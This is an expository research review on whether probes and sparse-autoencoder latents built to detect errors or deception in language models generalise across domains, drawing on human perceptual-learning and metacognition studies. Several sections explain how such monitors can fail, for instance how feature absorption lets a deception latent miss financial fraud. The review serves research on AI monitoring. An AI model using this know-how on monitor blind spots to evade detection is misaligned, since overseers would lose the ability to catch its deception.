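| Practice | Test | If training difficulty limits transfer | If test precision limits transfer |
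|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Coarse | transfer | transfer |
| Coarse | Fine | transfer | little transfer |
| Fine | Coarse | little transfer | transfer |
| Fine | Fine | little transfer | little transfer |

A developer might train a probe on blatant errors about geography and use it on legal work. If training difficulty limits transfer, the easy examples should produce a general detector, and adding subtle geographical errors could make it worse at law. If test precision limits transfer, the probe should catch blatant legal errors but miss subtle ones, and adding subtle geographical errors wouldn't help.

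The second row of the table states the training-difficulty account more optimistically than Ahissar and Hochstein do. In their theory, fine distinctions need low-level signals that easy practice doesn't reach, so an observer might do badly on them even though the easy learning was general. Liu and Weinshall tested easy practice followed by a hard task in a further experiment. People who had mastered the easy version in one direction could do the hard version in a new direction, but only after brief practice with the easy version in that new direction. Fine practice followed by a coarse test distinguishes the accounts more clearly.

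There is a geometric reason to expect precision to matter for probes. Suppose that true and false statements in a new domain differ along one direction, and that a probe from another domain uses a direction at an angle θ to it. If the remaining variation is equal in all directions, the probe's sensitivity is

d′ = D cos θ,

where D is the sensitivity of a probe aimed exactly right. At 60°, half of the sensitivity is lost. For blatant errors with a D of 5, AUROC falls only from almost 1.00 to 0.96. For subtle errors with a D of 1.5, it falls from 0.86 to 0.70. A badly aimed probe can thus transfer well on coarse distinctions and poorly on fine ones, even though its direction is equally wrong in both cases. Whether training on fine distinctions would improve its aim is a separate question, which the formula doesn't answer.

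In *Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli*, practice at telling very similar faces apart helped people distinguish less similar faces hidden in visual noise, which fits the task-precision account. However, neither account explains all of the results. Precision in the narrow sense of an angle can't explain why learning became specific to the trained orientation when Ahissar and Hochstein shortened the interval before the mask but kept the odd bar's tilt the same.

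### Practising for longer

The amount of practice also matters. In most experiments, people train until they stop improving, so researchers measure transfer only at the end of training. In *Specificity of perceptual learning increases with increased training*, Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2010) trained four groups of seven people for 2, 4, 8 or 12 blocks of 624 trials. The participants judged whether a small striped patch was tilted 5° clockwise or counterclockwise from a diagonal. They then switched to a different diagonal and different positions on the screen.

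The researchers measured performance by the contrast people needed to make the judgement. They measured transfer by the number of blocks of practice that would have produced the same performance as people showed at the switch. A group that kept everything it had learned would score the number of blocks it had practised.

| Blocks of practice | Transfer, noisy displays | Transfer, clear displays |
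|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

People with two blocks of practice kept nearly all of their improvement after the switch. In noisy displays, those with twelve blocks kept essentially none of it and then needed more contrast than the two-block group. The decline across the four groups was statistically significant in noisy displays (p = 0.03) but not in clear ones (p = 0.62). The group with the most practice also learned more slowly after the switch than it had at the start, whereas Liu and Weinshall's observers learned faster.

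Jeter and colleagues provide better evidence than the studies of chess or StarCraft that transfer shrinks as skill deepens. They assigned people to groups at random and kept the required precision the same throughout, so neither natural talent nor a change in the items explains the decline in transfer. But the skill they trained was very narrow, and the longest training lasted six days.

Jeter and colleagues interpret the result with a theory called reweighting. The brain decides which way a patch tilts by combining many visual signals, and practice adjusts how much weight each gets. Early practice produces weights that are useful for both versions of the task. Further practice tunes them to one version, and some of the new weights are wrong for the other. In this theory, learning becomes specific through changes in the connections between the visual signals and the decision, while the signals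 themselves can stay the same.

Reweighting resembles training a linear probe, which learns a set of weights w on fixed activations. More training on one domain could therefore make a probe more specific to that domain, even if the model has a direction shared across domains. For the same reason, a person's failure to transfer a visual skill from one version of a task to another doesn't show that the brain represents the two versions separately.

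*High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning* lists other influences: the number of trials in each session, the diversity of the training material, and whether people took a test in the new location beforehand. Diversity is the easiest of these to apply to probes, since developers can train them on several domains at once.

### A classifier for confidence

Metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, is the human ability most like error detection. Psychologists often measure it by asking people how confident they are after each answer. If people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they must have some signal that distinguishes the two. The question is whether people use the same signal for different tasks.

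Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) investigated this in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, using a method much like a probe transfer test. They scanned people with functional MRI during two tasks and analysed data from 24 of the 30 people they recruited. In the perception task, participants chose the brighter of two words or abstract shapes. In the memory task, they studied nine words or shapes and then picked the studied one from each of several pairs. The researchers adjusted the brightness differences to make the tasks about equally hard. Participants got 77% right in perception and 78% in memory, so a difference in difficulty couldn't easily explain a failure to transfer.

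On half the trials, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Morales and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish patterns of brain activity during low ratings (1 or 2) from those during high ratings (3 or 4). They trained it on one task and tested it on the other, and also trained and tested classifiers within each task. They focused on four regions chosen from earlier research. One was in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area, on the middle surface of the frontal lobes. Another was the precuneus, further back on the midline, and the remaining two were at the front of the left and right prefrontal cortex, towards the sides.

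| Region | Within a task | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal cortex | unclear (p = 0.025) | above chance (p = 0.010) |
| Precuneus | not above chance (p = 0.17) | above chance (p = 0.0001) |
| Left lateral prefrontal cortex | not above chance (p = 0.32) | not above chance (p = 0.19) |
| Right lateral prefrontal cortex | above chance (p = 0.001) | not above chance (p = 0.34) |

Morales and colleagues tested four brain regions, so they required a p-value below 0.0125. By that standard, the medial frontal cortex and the precuneus carried a confidence signal common to both tasks. The right lateral prefrontal cortex carried signals specific to each task. Decoding accuracy in that region was 62% within a task, compared with 50% for guessing, and was significantly higher than accuracy across tasks.

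Oddly, the precuneus classifier worked across tasks but not within them, perhaps because the within-task classifier had less training data. Each task supplied six patterns of activity, one for low and one for high confidence in each of three scanning runs. The across-task classifier trained on all six, while the within-task classifier trained on four and was tested on the other two. The smaller training set makes the difference in the right prefrontal cortex more convincing, but it also means that the precuneus results can't show that all of the region's confidence signal was shared across tasks.

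A classifier might also have succeeded across tasks by detecting finger movements instead of confidence, because participants gave low ratings with the index and middle fingers and high ratings with the ring and little fingers. On the other half of the trials, participants rated nothing and just pressed a number that the computer had highlighted. Morales and colleagues used these trials to identify and exclude areas whose activity reflected the button presses. When they searched the whole brain, they still found a shared confidence signal in many areas, mostly near the midline. They also found task-specific signals alongside the shared one in the medial frontal cortex.

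In the medial frontal cortex, but not in the precuneus, a classifier trained on confidence could also tell correct from incorrect answers when participants weren't giving ratings. A confidence signal can therefore be general across tasks without detecting errors, although these comparisons were statistically weaker because Morales and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of regions.

### Are some people better judges of themselves?

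If one process supports self-monitoring in every task, people who are good at it in one task should be good at it in others. In the brain-imaging experiment, the correlation between self-monitoring in memory and in perception was close to zero, but 24 people are too few to tell whether the two are related. A second analysis estimated the correlation at 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.83.

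In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tested 181 young adults on four tasks. They remembered pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and manipulated short strings of letters and numbers in their heads. Each task had 40 trials, and in each trial participants chose between two answers and rated their confidence.

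People who do well at a task can also seem better at judging their own answers, so Mazancieux and colleagues needed a measure that separates the two. They used

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′.

Here d′ is a person's sensitivity in the task itself. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity at which an ideal judge's confidence ratings would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's ratings do. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and a lower ratio means that some of that information is lost.

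Efficiency was correlated in all six pairs of tasks, with estimates from 0.28 to 0.69. All but the lowest correlation, between word-pair memory and dots, were statistically distinguishable from zero. Squaring the correlations suggests that a common ability accounts for 7% to 48% of the variation in efficiency, depending on the tasks. Some of the correlations held even for pairs of tasks in which performance was unrelated.

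The strength of this evidence depends on the statistical method. The main analysis estimated everyone's efficiency together and allowed for the uncertainty in each score. When the researchers calculated a separate score for each person, only two correlations were significant, at 0.21 and 0.25. Measurement noise from only 40 trials would weaken the correlations, and in simulations with that few trials, the main method came closer to the true values. But the researchers had registered a different analysis in advance, and they recommend repeating the study with more trials.

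*Thinking about thinking* (Vaccaro and Fleming, 2018) combined 47 brain-imaging studies with a total of 2,215 participants. Studies of memory and of decision-making both found activity related to metacognition in the medial frontal cortex and the insula. The parahippocampal cortex, which is close to the brain's main memory structures, showed this activity only in the memory studies, and the right anterior prefrontal cortex showed it only in the decision-making studies.

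However, most of the studies covered only one kind of task, and the decision studies mostly used vision, so the differences may reflect the material that participants saw. The shared areas are also weaker evidence of a general representation than a classifier that transfers between tasks, since two tasks can activate the same area in different patterns. The closest match to an error monitor would be how accurately people's confidence tracks their errors. Vaccaro and Fleming found no consistent result for this, but only 11 studies had measured it.

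Overall, the evidence favours a mixture of shared and task-specific signals. Such a mixture would be useful because people need to compare their confidence across unrelated tasks to choose between them, and they need to know which task a doubt refers to before they can change their approach. Morales and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may either add information about the task to a general signal, or first estimate confidence for the current task and then pass the result to medial areas. Their data fit both possibilities.

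A classifier trained on one task will usually pick up both kinds of signal. In a simple model, the activity pattern in task k is

h = c(g + sₖ) + noise,

where c is the level of confidence, g is a shared direction and sₖ is a direction specific to the task. A classifier trained on task 1 learns to use g + s₁. In task 2, g still carries information about confidence but s₁ doesn't. If g and the specific directions are equally strong and at right angles to one another, and the noise is equal in all directions, the classifier's d′ falls by half. The directions it would have learned from the two tasks are 60° apart, the angle used in the calculation about subtle errors. A sizeable transfer gap can therefore appear even though a shared direction is present and accounts for half of the signal.

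### Where the analogy with probes breaks down

In the perceptual learning experiments, practice may have changed the observers' visual representations, how the observers read those representations, or both. Training a probe changes only the weights w, while the model and its activations stay fixed. If Ahissar and Hochstein are right that hard practice alters low-level visual cells, the AI counterpart is further training of the model itself. Reweighting and Liu and Weinshall's search are better analogies for training a probe because they leave the underlying signals unchanged.

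The Eureka effect may not apply to logistic regression either. People seem to need an easy example to discover where to look, but logistic regression uses every coordinate of an activation from the start. With enough labelled hard examples, it can find a direction without any easy ones.

Morales and colleagues avoided this difference because training their classifier couldn't change the brain activity it was trained on. But each measurement in a brain scan averages over a very large number of neurons, which may hide a shared signal, whereas researchers can record every activation in a model they have access to. Morales and colleagues also made the two tasks equally hard, so the experiment can't show whether the shared confidence signal would weaken or break up as the tasks got harder.

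## Feature splitting in wider dictionaries and specialisation in larger models

To train a probe, researchers have to choose a property and label examples of it. Another interpretability method needs no labels. Researchers train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of recurring parts, then work out what the parts stand for. When the network has more parts to use, a broad one such as "mathematics" tends to split into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry".

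If a model's own signal for deception split this way, a monitor trained on everyday lies could miss accounting fraud. But the second network can produce narrow parts even when nothing in the model has split, because its training objective rewards them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on. Each entry in this list is a latent. Latents are never negative, and for any one token nearly all of them are zero. Each latent also has a direction in activation space, and these directions together form the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents:

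ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here d₁ is the direction of the first latent, and b is the same for every token. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Researchers include the penalty because they assume that a model can represent many concepts but that any one token involves only a few. Some designs instead limit the number of active latents. After training, researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most.

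Trenton Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023. Dorrell (2026) retells one of their examples in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. A small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary instead had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

Splitting of this kind does little harm if researchers can find all the resulting latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word. One dictionary had two latents for L, one for capitals and one for lower case. A classifier that used both did clearly better than one that used either alone, so researchers could combine the two into a general L detector.

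### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect. But the latent was inactive on the word "short", and a different latent that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

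The model still represented that "short" begins with S. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched this latent off, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction. The narrow latent had taken over the general latent's role for this word, which is why they call this absorption.

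To measure how often this happens, they first identify the latents that together detect a letter. They then collect the words that a logistic regression probe classifies correctly but that activate none of those latents. For each word, they estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's spelling. They count the word as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's output scores. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

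Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents per token. The reported rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent is only weakly active.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose every deceptive input contains a component g, and 20% of these inputs also contain a component f, which represents something found only in financial deception, such as a disguised loss. The two components are at right angles and each has length 1. A dictionary could have one latent for g and another for f. It could instead have a general latent for g and a finance latent for g + f, with the general latent inactive on inputs that contain f.

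| Deceptive input | Share | Active latents, separate | Active latents, merged | Reading along g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 80% | general | general | 1 |
| g + f | 20% | general, finance | finance | 1 |
| Average number active | | 1.2 | 1.0 | |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the merged one uses fewer latents. With the merged dictionary, a monitor based on the general latent would miss all financial deception. A probe along g would catch every case, because g has the same strength in all of them.

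Chanin and colleagues prove the general version for a gradual merger. Let p be the share of inputs with both components, q the share with g alone, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The average penalty is then proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q.

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, it falls from 1.2 to 1.0 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The incentive exists at any frequency of financial deception above zero, but it is weaker when such cases are rare.

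In the proof, the merged direction can be longer than the others. In many dictionaries, every direction has a fixed length of 1, so the finance latent would need a value of √2 instead of 1 to rebuild g + f. The average penalty would then be about 1.08, still less than 1.2.

The example also depends on f never occurring without g. Ordinary financial vocabulary wouldn't qualify as f, since honest accounts contain it too. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data in which the narrow feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent stayed active when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would miss these cases as well.

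Training may not produce what the objective rewards. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features. None merged the features, and none recovered all the true ones. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were mostly far from the true features, with median cosine similarities of 0.5 to 0.7.

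### What splitting says about the model

A dictionary could split a concept in either of two very different models. In the first, financial deception has the activation g + f, as above. In the second, it has an activation u at right angles to g. Someone reading example passages could not tell the merged dictionary for the first model from the natural dictionary for the second, because each has one latent that is active on most deception but not on financial deception, and another that is active only on financial deception.

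A probe along g scores financial deception at 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Only the second model has the domain-specific directions that would make a monitor fail.

The angle between the two latents' directions should also help distinguish the models, since it is 45° in the first and 90° in the second, but it is hard to interpret in practice. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, an angle of about 83°, yet it carried enough of the S direction to determine the model's spelling.

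Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is. "General deception" and "financial deception" break this rule if both are active on financial cases, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both, however the model organises the concepts. Dorrell also shows that as dictionaries widen, the optimal one keeps dividing the data until each distinct direction among the activations has its own latent. The number of pieces therefore depends on the width the researcher chose.

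Splitting can improve the objective even when there is no hierarchy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that Makelov and colleagues published in 2025. The data were points scattered around two centres in 100 dimensions, so the correct dictionary had two latents. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and penalty than the best two-latent dictionary, for every penalty weight up to about 7. With so many directions available, one presumably tends to lie closer to an individual point than the centre does.

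Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The position of a name in a sentence, a property with only two possible values, was spread over at least ten latents. These were active on small sets of prompts that hardly overlapped and had no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues know of no study showing that these latents have different functions in the model.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a related result for concepts that occupy several dimensions. Under the penalty used above, adding a direction for such a concept can reduce the loss even when the dictionary already has enough directions to represent it. This result doesn't extend to designs that limit the number of active latents.

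A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well, or have readable latents, without having learned the model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three common autoencoder designs explained 67% to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, though a fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Shi and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping the dictionary's directions fixed at their random starting values. Language models given a short description of a latent could predict when it would be active with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. A researcher could therefore find many convincing domain-specific latents in a dictionary whose directions were never trained.

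None of this shows that models keep their concepts general. It means that a list of narrow latents isn't evidence that they don't.

### Latents as detectors

A monitor could still use latents if they detected deception or misuse better than ordinary probes. They might do better when training data is scarce, because the classifier could select from existing concepts instead of searching the whole activation space. They might also transfer better, since a latent for a general concept should not respond to incidental patterns in one training set.

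In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested these possibilities with scarce training data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples, and test data that differed from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, logistic regression on the activations did better on average than classifiers built on latents in all four conditions, although the classifiers built on latents did better on some individual datasets. Adding latents to a set of standard methods didn't consistently help. In another 2025 comparison, Wu and colleagues found that dictionary methods weren't competitive with probes and other simple methods at detecting concepts.

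The fourth condition most closely resembles moving a monitor to a new domain, and latents showed no general advantage there. These tests give no reason to expect that replacing a probe's direction with a named latent would make a monitor more general, though they don't measure deception detection on hard tasks.

Board games allow a stricter test because the true state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for how well individual latents identified properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The dictionaries scored 0.85 when the researchers combined several latents to rebuild the board. Dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the model scored 0.11 and 0.01 on the two measures, so the latents captured some of what the model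 had learned about chess, though they missed much of what a probe could recover.

Absorption would make such gaps a particular problem in a monitor. A developer might test a deception latent on ordinary lies, see few errors, and then deploy it in a field where a narrower latent activates instead. Adding the narrower latent would solve the problem, but finding it requires examples from that field, and the developer could have used those examples to train a probe.

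Dorrell found that real dictionaries satisfied the conditions for optimality on their training data, but increasingly failed them as the test data became more distant from it. A dictionary trained on general text may therefore describe specialised work less well, even if the model represents that work in the same way.

### Dictionaries that keep general latents

Newer designs are meant to remove the incentive for absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange the dictionary in nested groups. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and so does each larger group, which includes the smaller ones.

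In the deception example, suppose the smallest group contains the general latent but not the finance one. If the general latent is inactive on g + f, this group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, only f is missing and the error is 1. Minimising this group's error therefore favours keeping the general latent active on financial deception.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning narrow latents to broader parents. A narrow latent can be active only when its parent is, which prevents it from replacing the parent. The broad latents must also reconstruct the activation before the narrow ones add detail. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that are often active or reconstruct their inputs badly.

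Cao and colleagues compared these designs on GPT-2 small, mostly with about 24,000 latents. Matryoshka and Tree autoencoders both had less splitting and absorption than a standard design that limits the number of active latents. Tree did better than Matryoshka in small dictionaries and about as well in large ones. An earlier benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, which Shi and colleagues describe, also favoured Matryoshka. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 made absorption worse in every other design.

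But a parent latent can be active whenever its child is and still be unrelated to it. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. To exclude such pairs, they check that the parent's direction also helps to reconstruct the child's concept. Some unrelated pairs still remain in the trees, and many latents are never active.

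These designs make dictionaries easier to interpret, and a general deception latent found in one of them would be more trustworthy. But the absorption scores come from tests on the first letters of words. Applying them to deception assumes that the model has a general deception direction for the dictionary to preserve, which is the point in dispute.

### Neurons that recur in different models

Studying the model's own neurons avoids relying on a second network with its own objective. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which computes a long list of intermediate numbers before it updates the activation, and each position in that list is a neuron.

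The neuron studies below are relevant to the second premise of the argument about monitors, that a model's representations become more specialised as it becomes more capable. They don't test the third premise, because none of them measured a signal for truth, deception or harm.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied what they call Rosetta Neurons, which behave alike in separately trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through pairs of models of similar size. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in the other whose activations correlated most closely with its own across the tokens. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters.

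The number of Rosetta Neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N according to a power law:

R = cNᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Larger models have more Rosetta Neurons, but because α is below 1, these make up a smaller share of all neurons. The models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a fiftyfold increase. At these exponents, the number of Rosetta Neurons would rise by a factor of 7 to 15 over that range, while their share would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest model. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend with size, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the result. Vision models followed a similar law.

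Dravid and colleagues then examined what the matched neurons respond to in the Pythia models. They collected the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and sorted them into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose, and conversation. As model size increased, code and mathematics made up a growing share of these passages relative to how common they were in the text, while the shares of prose and conversation fell. Neurons without a match showed no such shift. All the Pythia models had trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code.

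A single neuron could be very specific. Dravid and colleagues used one from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick JavaScript files out of a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection.

This is the clearest evidence here that some representations become more specialised in larger models. It could mean that specialised neurons replace general ones, or that they are added to them. Dravid and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that implies addition. They rank features by how useful they are for predicting text and assume that a model has a limited capacity for giving features clean neurons of their own. The best allocation gives the feature at rank r an isolation of

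s = (r₀ / r)ᵝ − 1

for every rank below a cutoff r₀, and zero beyond it. Here β, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly usefulness declines with rank. A larger model has a higher cutoff, so rarer features, such as those of a programming language, get neurons of their own. But a higher cutoff also raises s for every feature that was already below it. Common features keep their neurons, and those neurons become cleaner.

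If the explanation is right, larger models resemble the American schoolchildren whose specific abilities grew while their general ability stayed as important as before. But the explanation is still an idealised model, and the measurements don't show whether individual general neurons survive. Dravid and colleagues also point out that much of a model's computation may involve combinations of neurons that their matching can't find. A direction for truth could be one of these combinations, since a linear probe can combine thousands of coordinates.

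### Specialisation during training

Following one model through its training is closer to the human studies of practice than comparing models of different sizes. Several groups have looked for specialisation in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward block into many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by subject, with one handling medicine and another code, for example.

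In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron inside the experts of six models by the size of its contribution to the output, including the router's weight for its expert. They then selected the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The models use different neurons for different material, but the overlap between domains is well above the roughly 6% that random selection would produce.

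Format mattered as well as subject. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with tasks that required a written answer, keeping the subject or language the same. Averaged over several selection sizes, the overlap was 35% between formats and 61% to 67% within the same format. If a monitor trained on multiple-choice questions about medicine performed worse on medical reports, the change of format alone might explain the drop, since the domain is the same.

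Zhou and colleagues also examined models saved at different points in training. The neuron sets for different domains were already distinct after 20 billion tokens and remained so. The ranking of neurons by importance changed a great deal during initial training, with a correlation between the first and last saved versions of 0.34 in one model and 0.45 in another. Later training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences changed the rankings much less.

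On this evidence, domain specialisation emerges early, before a model becomes highly skilled, and persists while the model changes which neurons it uses. This seems to conflict with the growing specialisation of Rosetta Neurons, but Dravid and colleagues compared models of different sizes, while Zhou and colleagues compared one model at different stages. The two studies also used different measures, so a larger mixture-of-experts model might still be more specialised than a smaller one.

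### Subjects and languages

The degree of specialisation also depends on what counts as a domain. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared academic subjects with languages and code in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They calculated what share of each neuron's activity came from each of four domains. A neuron with no preference would have a 25% share in each, and they counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share in any one domain exceeded 60%.

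None of the 939,008 neurons passed the threshold when the domains were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A linear probe could still identify a question's subject from the activations with more than 85% accuracy. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code.

Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain. In the second set, this badly damaged the model's predictions in the matching domain (a language or code) and had almost no effect on the other domains. The average damage was greater in the larger models, but the three models came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

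Switching off the code neurons also reduced accuracy on school-level mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did. The problems were in English, but the models solved them partly with neurons that are most active on code. The divisions inside a model can therefore differ from the ones people draw between subjects.

A neuron can be among the most important for medicine without being active mainly on medicine, so the absence of subject neurons does not necessarily contradict the separate neuron sets that Zhou and colleagues found for mathematics and medicine. In the mixture-of-experts models, only 28% to 40% of the neurons selected for a domain were selected for that domain alone.

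For monitoring, the more worrying result may be how easily a probe can identify the subject. If most of the deceptive examples in a training set are about finance and most of the honest ones are about cooking, a probe can learn to separate finance from cooking. It would then fail on new subjects, even though the model has no separate neurons for them and might have a general direction for deception. The remedy is to balance subjects across the deceptive and honest examples, which requires no change to the model.

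### A general factor in benchmark scores

Language models seem hardly specialised when judged by their scores on standard tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. If the loadings are similar, the average correlation between two benchmarks is about 0.75, more than twice the figure for the Irish schoolchildren's mental tests.

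The comparison with people is misleading, though, because language models differ enormously in size. A larger model trained on more text tends to do better at everything. This produces a strong general factor even if each model uses separate mechanisms for law, chemistry and arithmetic, as long as they all improve with size.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found evidence for this explanation in public leaderboard results. The dominant factor in a conventional analysis appeared to be a proxy for model scale. Kearns proposed an alternative in which scale influences several capabilities, which determine the scores with some measurement error. This alternative removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better after accounting for complexity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately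 than an existing method that condenses benchmark scores into a few capability measures without allowing for measurement error.

A general factor across models is therefore weak evidence about whether any one model has general representations. A single analysis of all 156 models also does not show whether the factor weakens among the most capable ones, as Spearman's law would predict.

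## Probes for truth and correctness moved between domains

Training a probe on one domain, such as trivia, and testing it on another, such as biology, within the same model avoids the problem of comparing models of different sizes. Some probes transfer perfectly between subjects, while others do little better than guessing. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the probes classify and in what else changes along with the subject.

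### True statements and correct answers

Probes for truth classify statements that the model reads, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and the labels depend only on the facts. Probes for correctness classify the model's own answers, so the labels for the same question can differ between models.

Datasets of statements often contain true and false versions of the same fact, so a probe can't infer the label from the topic. But when a model answers each question once, its right and wrong answers belong to different questions. A probe can then score well by recognising the questions this model tends to get wrong, such as those about obscure people. That cue would be useless in arithmetic, even if the model had a shared direction for truth.

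When a model makes an honest mistake, it may represent its wrong answer as true, and even a perfect truth probe will then miss the error. A monitor for honest mistakes therefore needs something closer to a signal of uncertainty.

The two signals overlap. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. In one test, a probe accepted about 80% of the answers sampled from a model, but only 64% of the accepted answers were correct.

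### Seven question-answering tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* provides the main evidence that correctness signals differ between tasks. Azizian and colleagues had three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA test general knowledge, SQuAD tests reading comprehension and BioASQ covers biology. SVAMP has simple arithmetic questions and GSM8K has longer word problems. Another language model labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

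The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the end of the answer. They transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine similarity between the probes' directions was below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call this near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Probes transferred well between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the cosine similarity was above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity between directions explained about a third of the variation in how much AUROC fell under transfer.

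Sparse probes, trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, performed as well as the ordinary probes. For most pairs of tasks, the sparse probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used, compared with more than 30% for pairs that transferred well. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks rely on different information. If several coordinates carry the same information, the penalty may keep one and discard the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps.

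Training probes on more tasks didn't make them transfer reliably to new ones. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever task they left out. This happened on GSM8K even though the training tasks included SVAMP, which has easier math questions. A more complex detector, which could send each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better.

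They then used labels from the seventh task to find the best combination of the six other probes' directions. This combination still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task that could use any direction, so the six directions together missed some of the information useful for that task.

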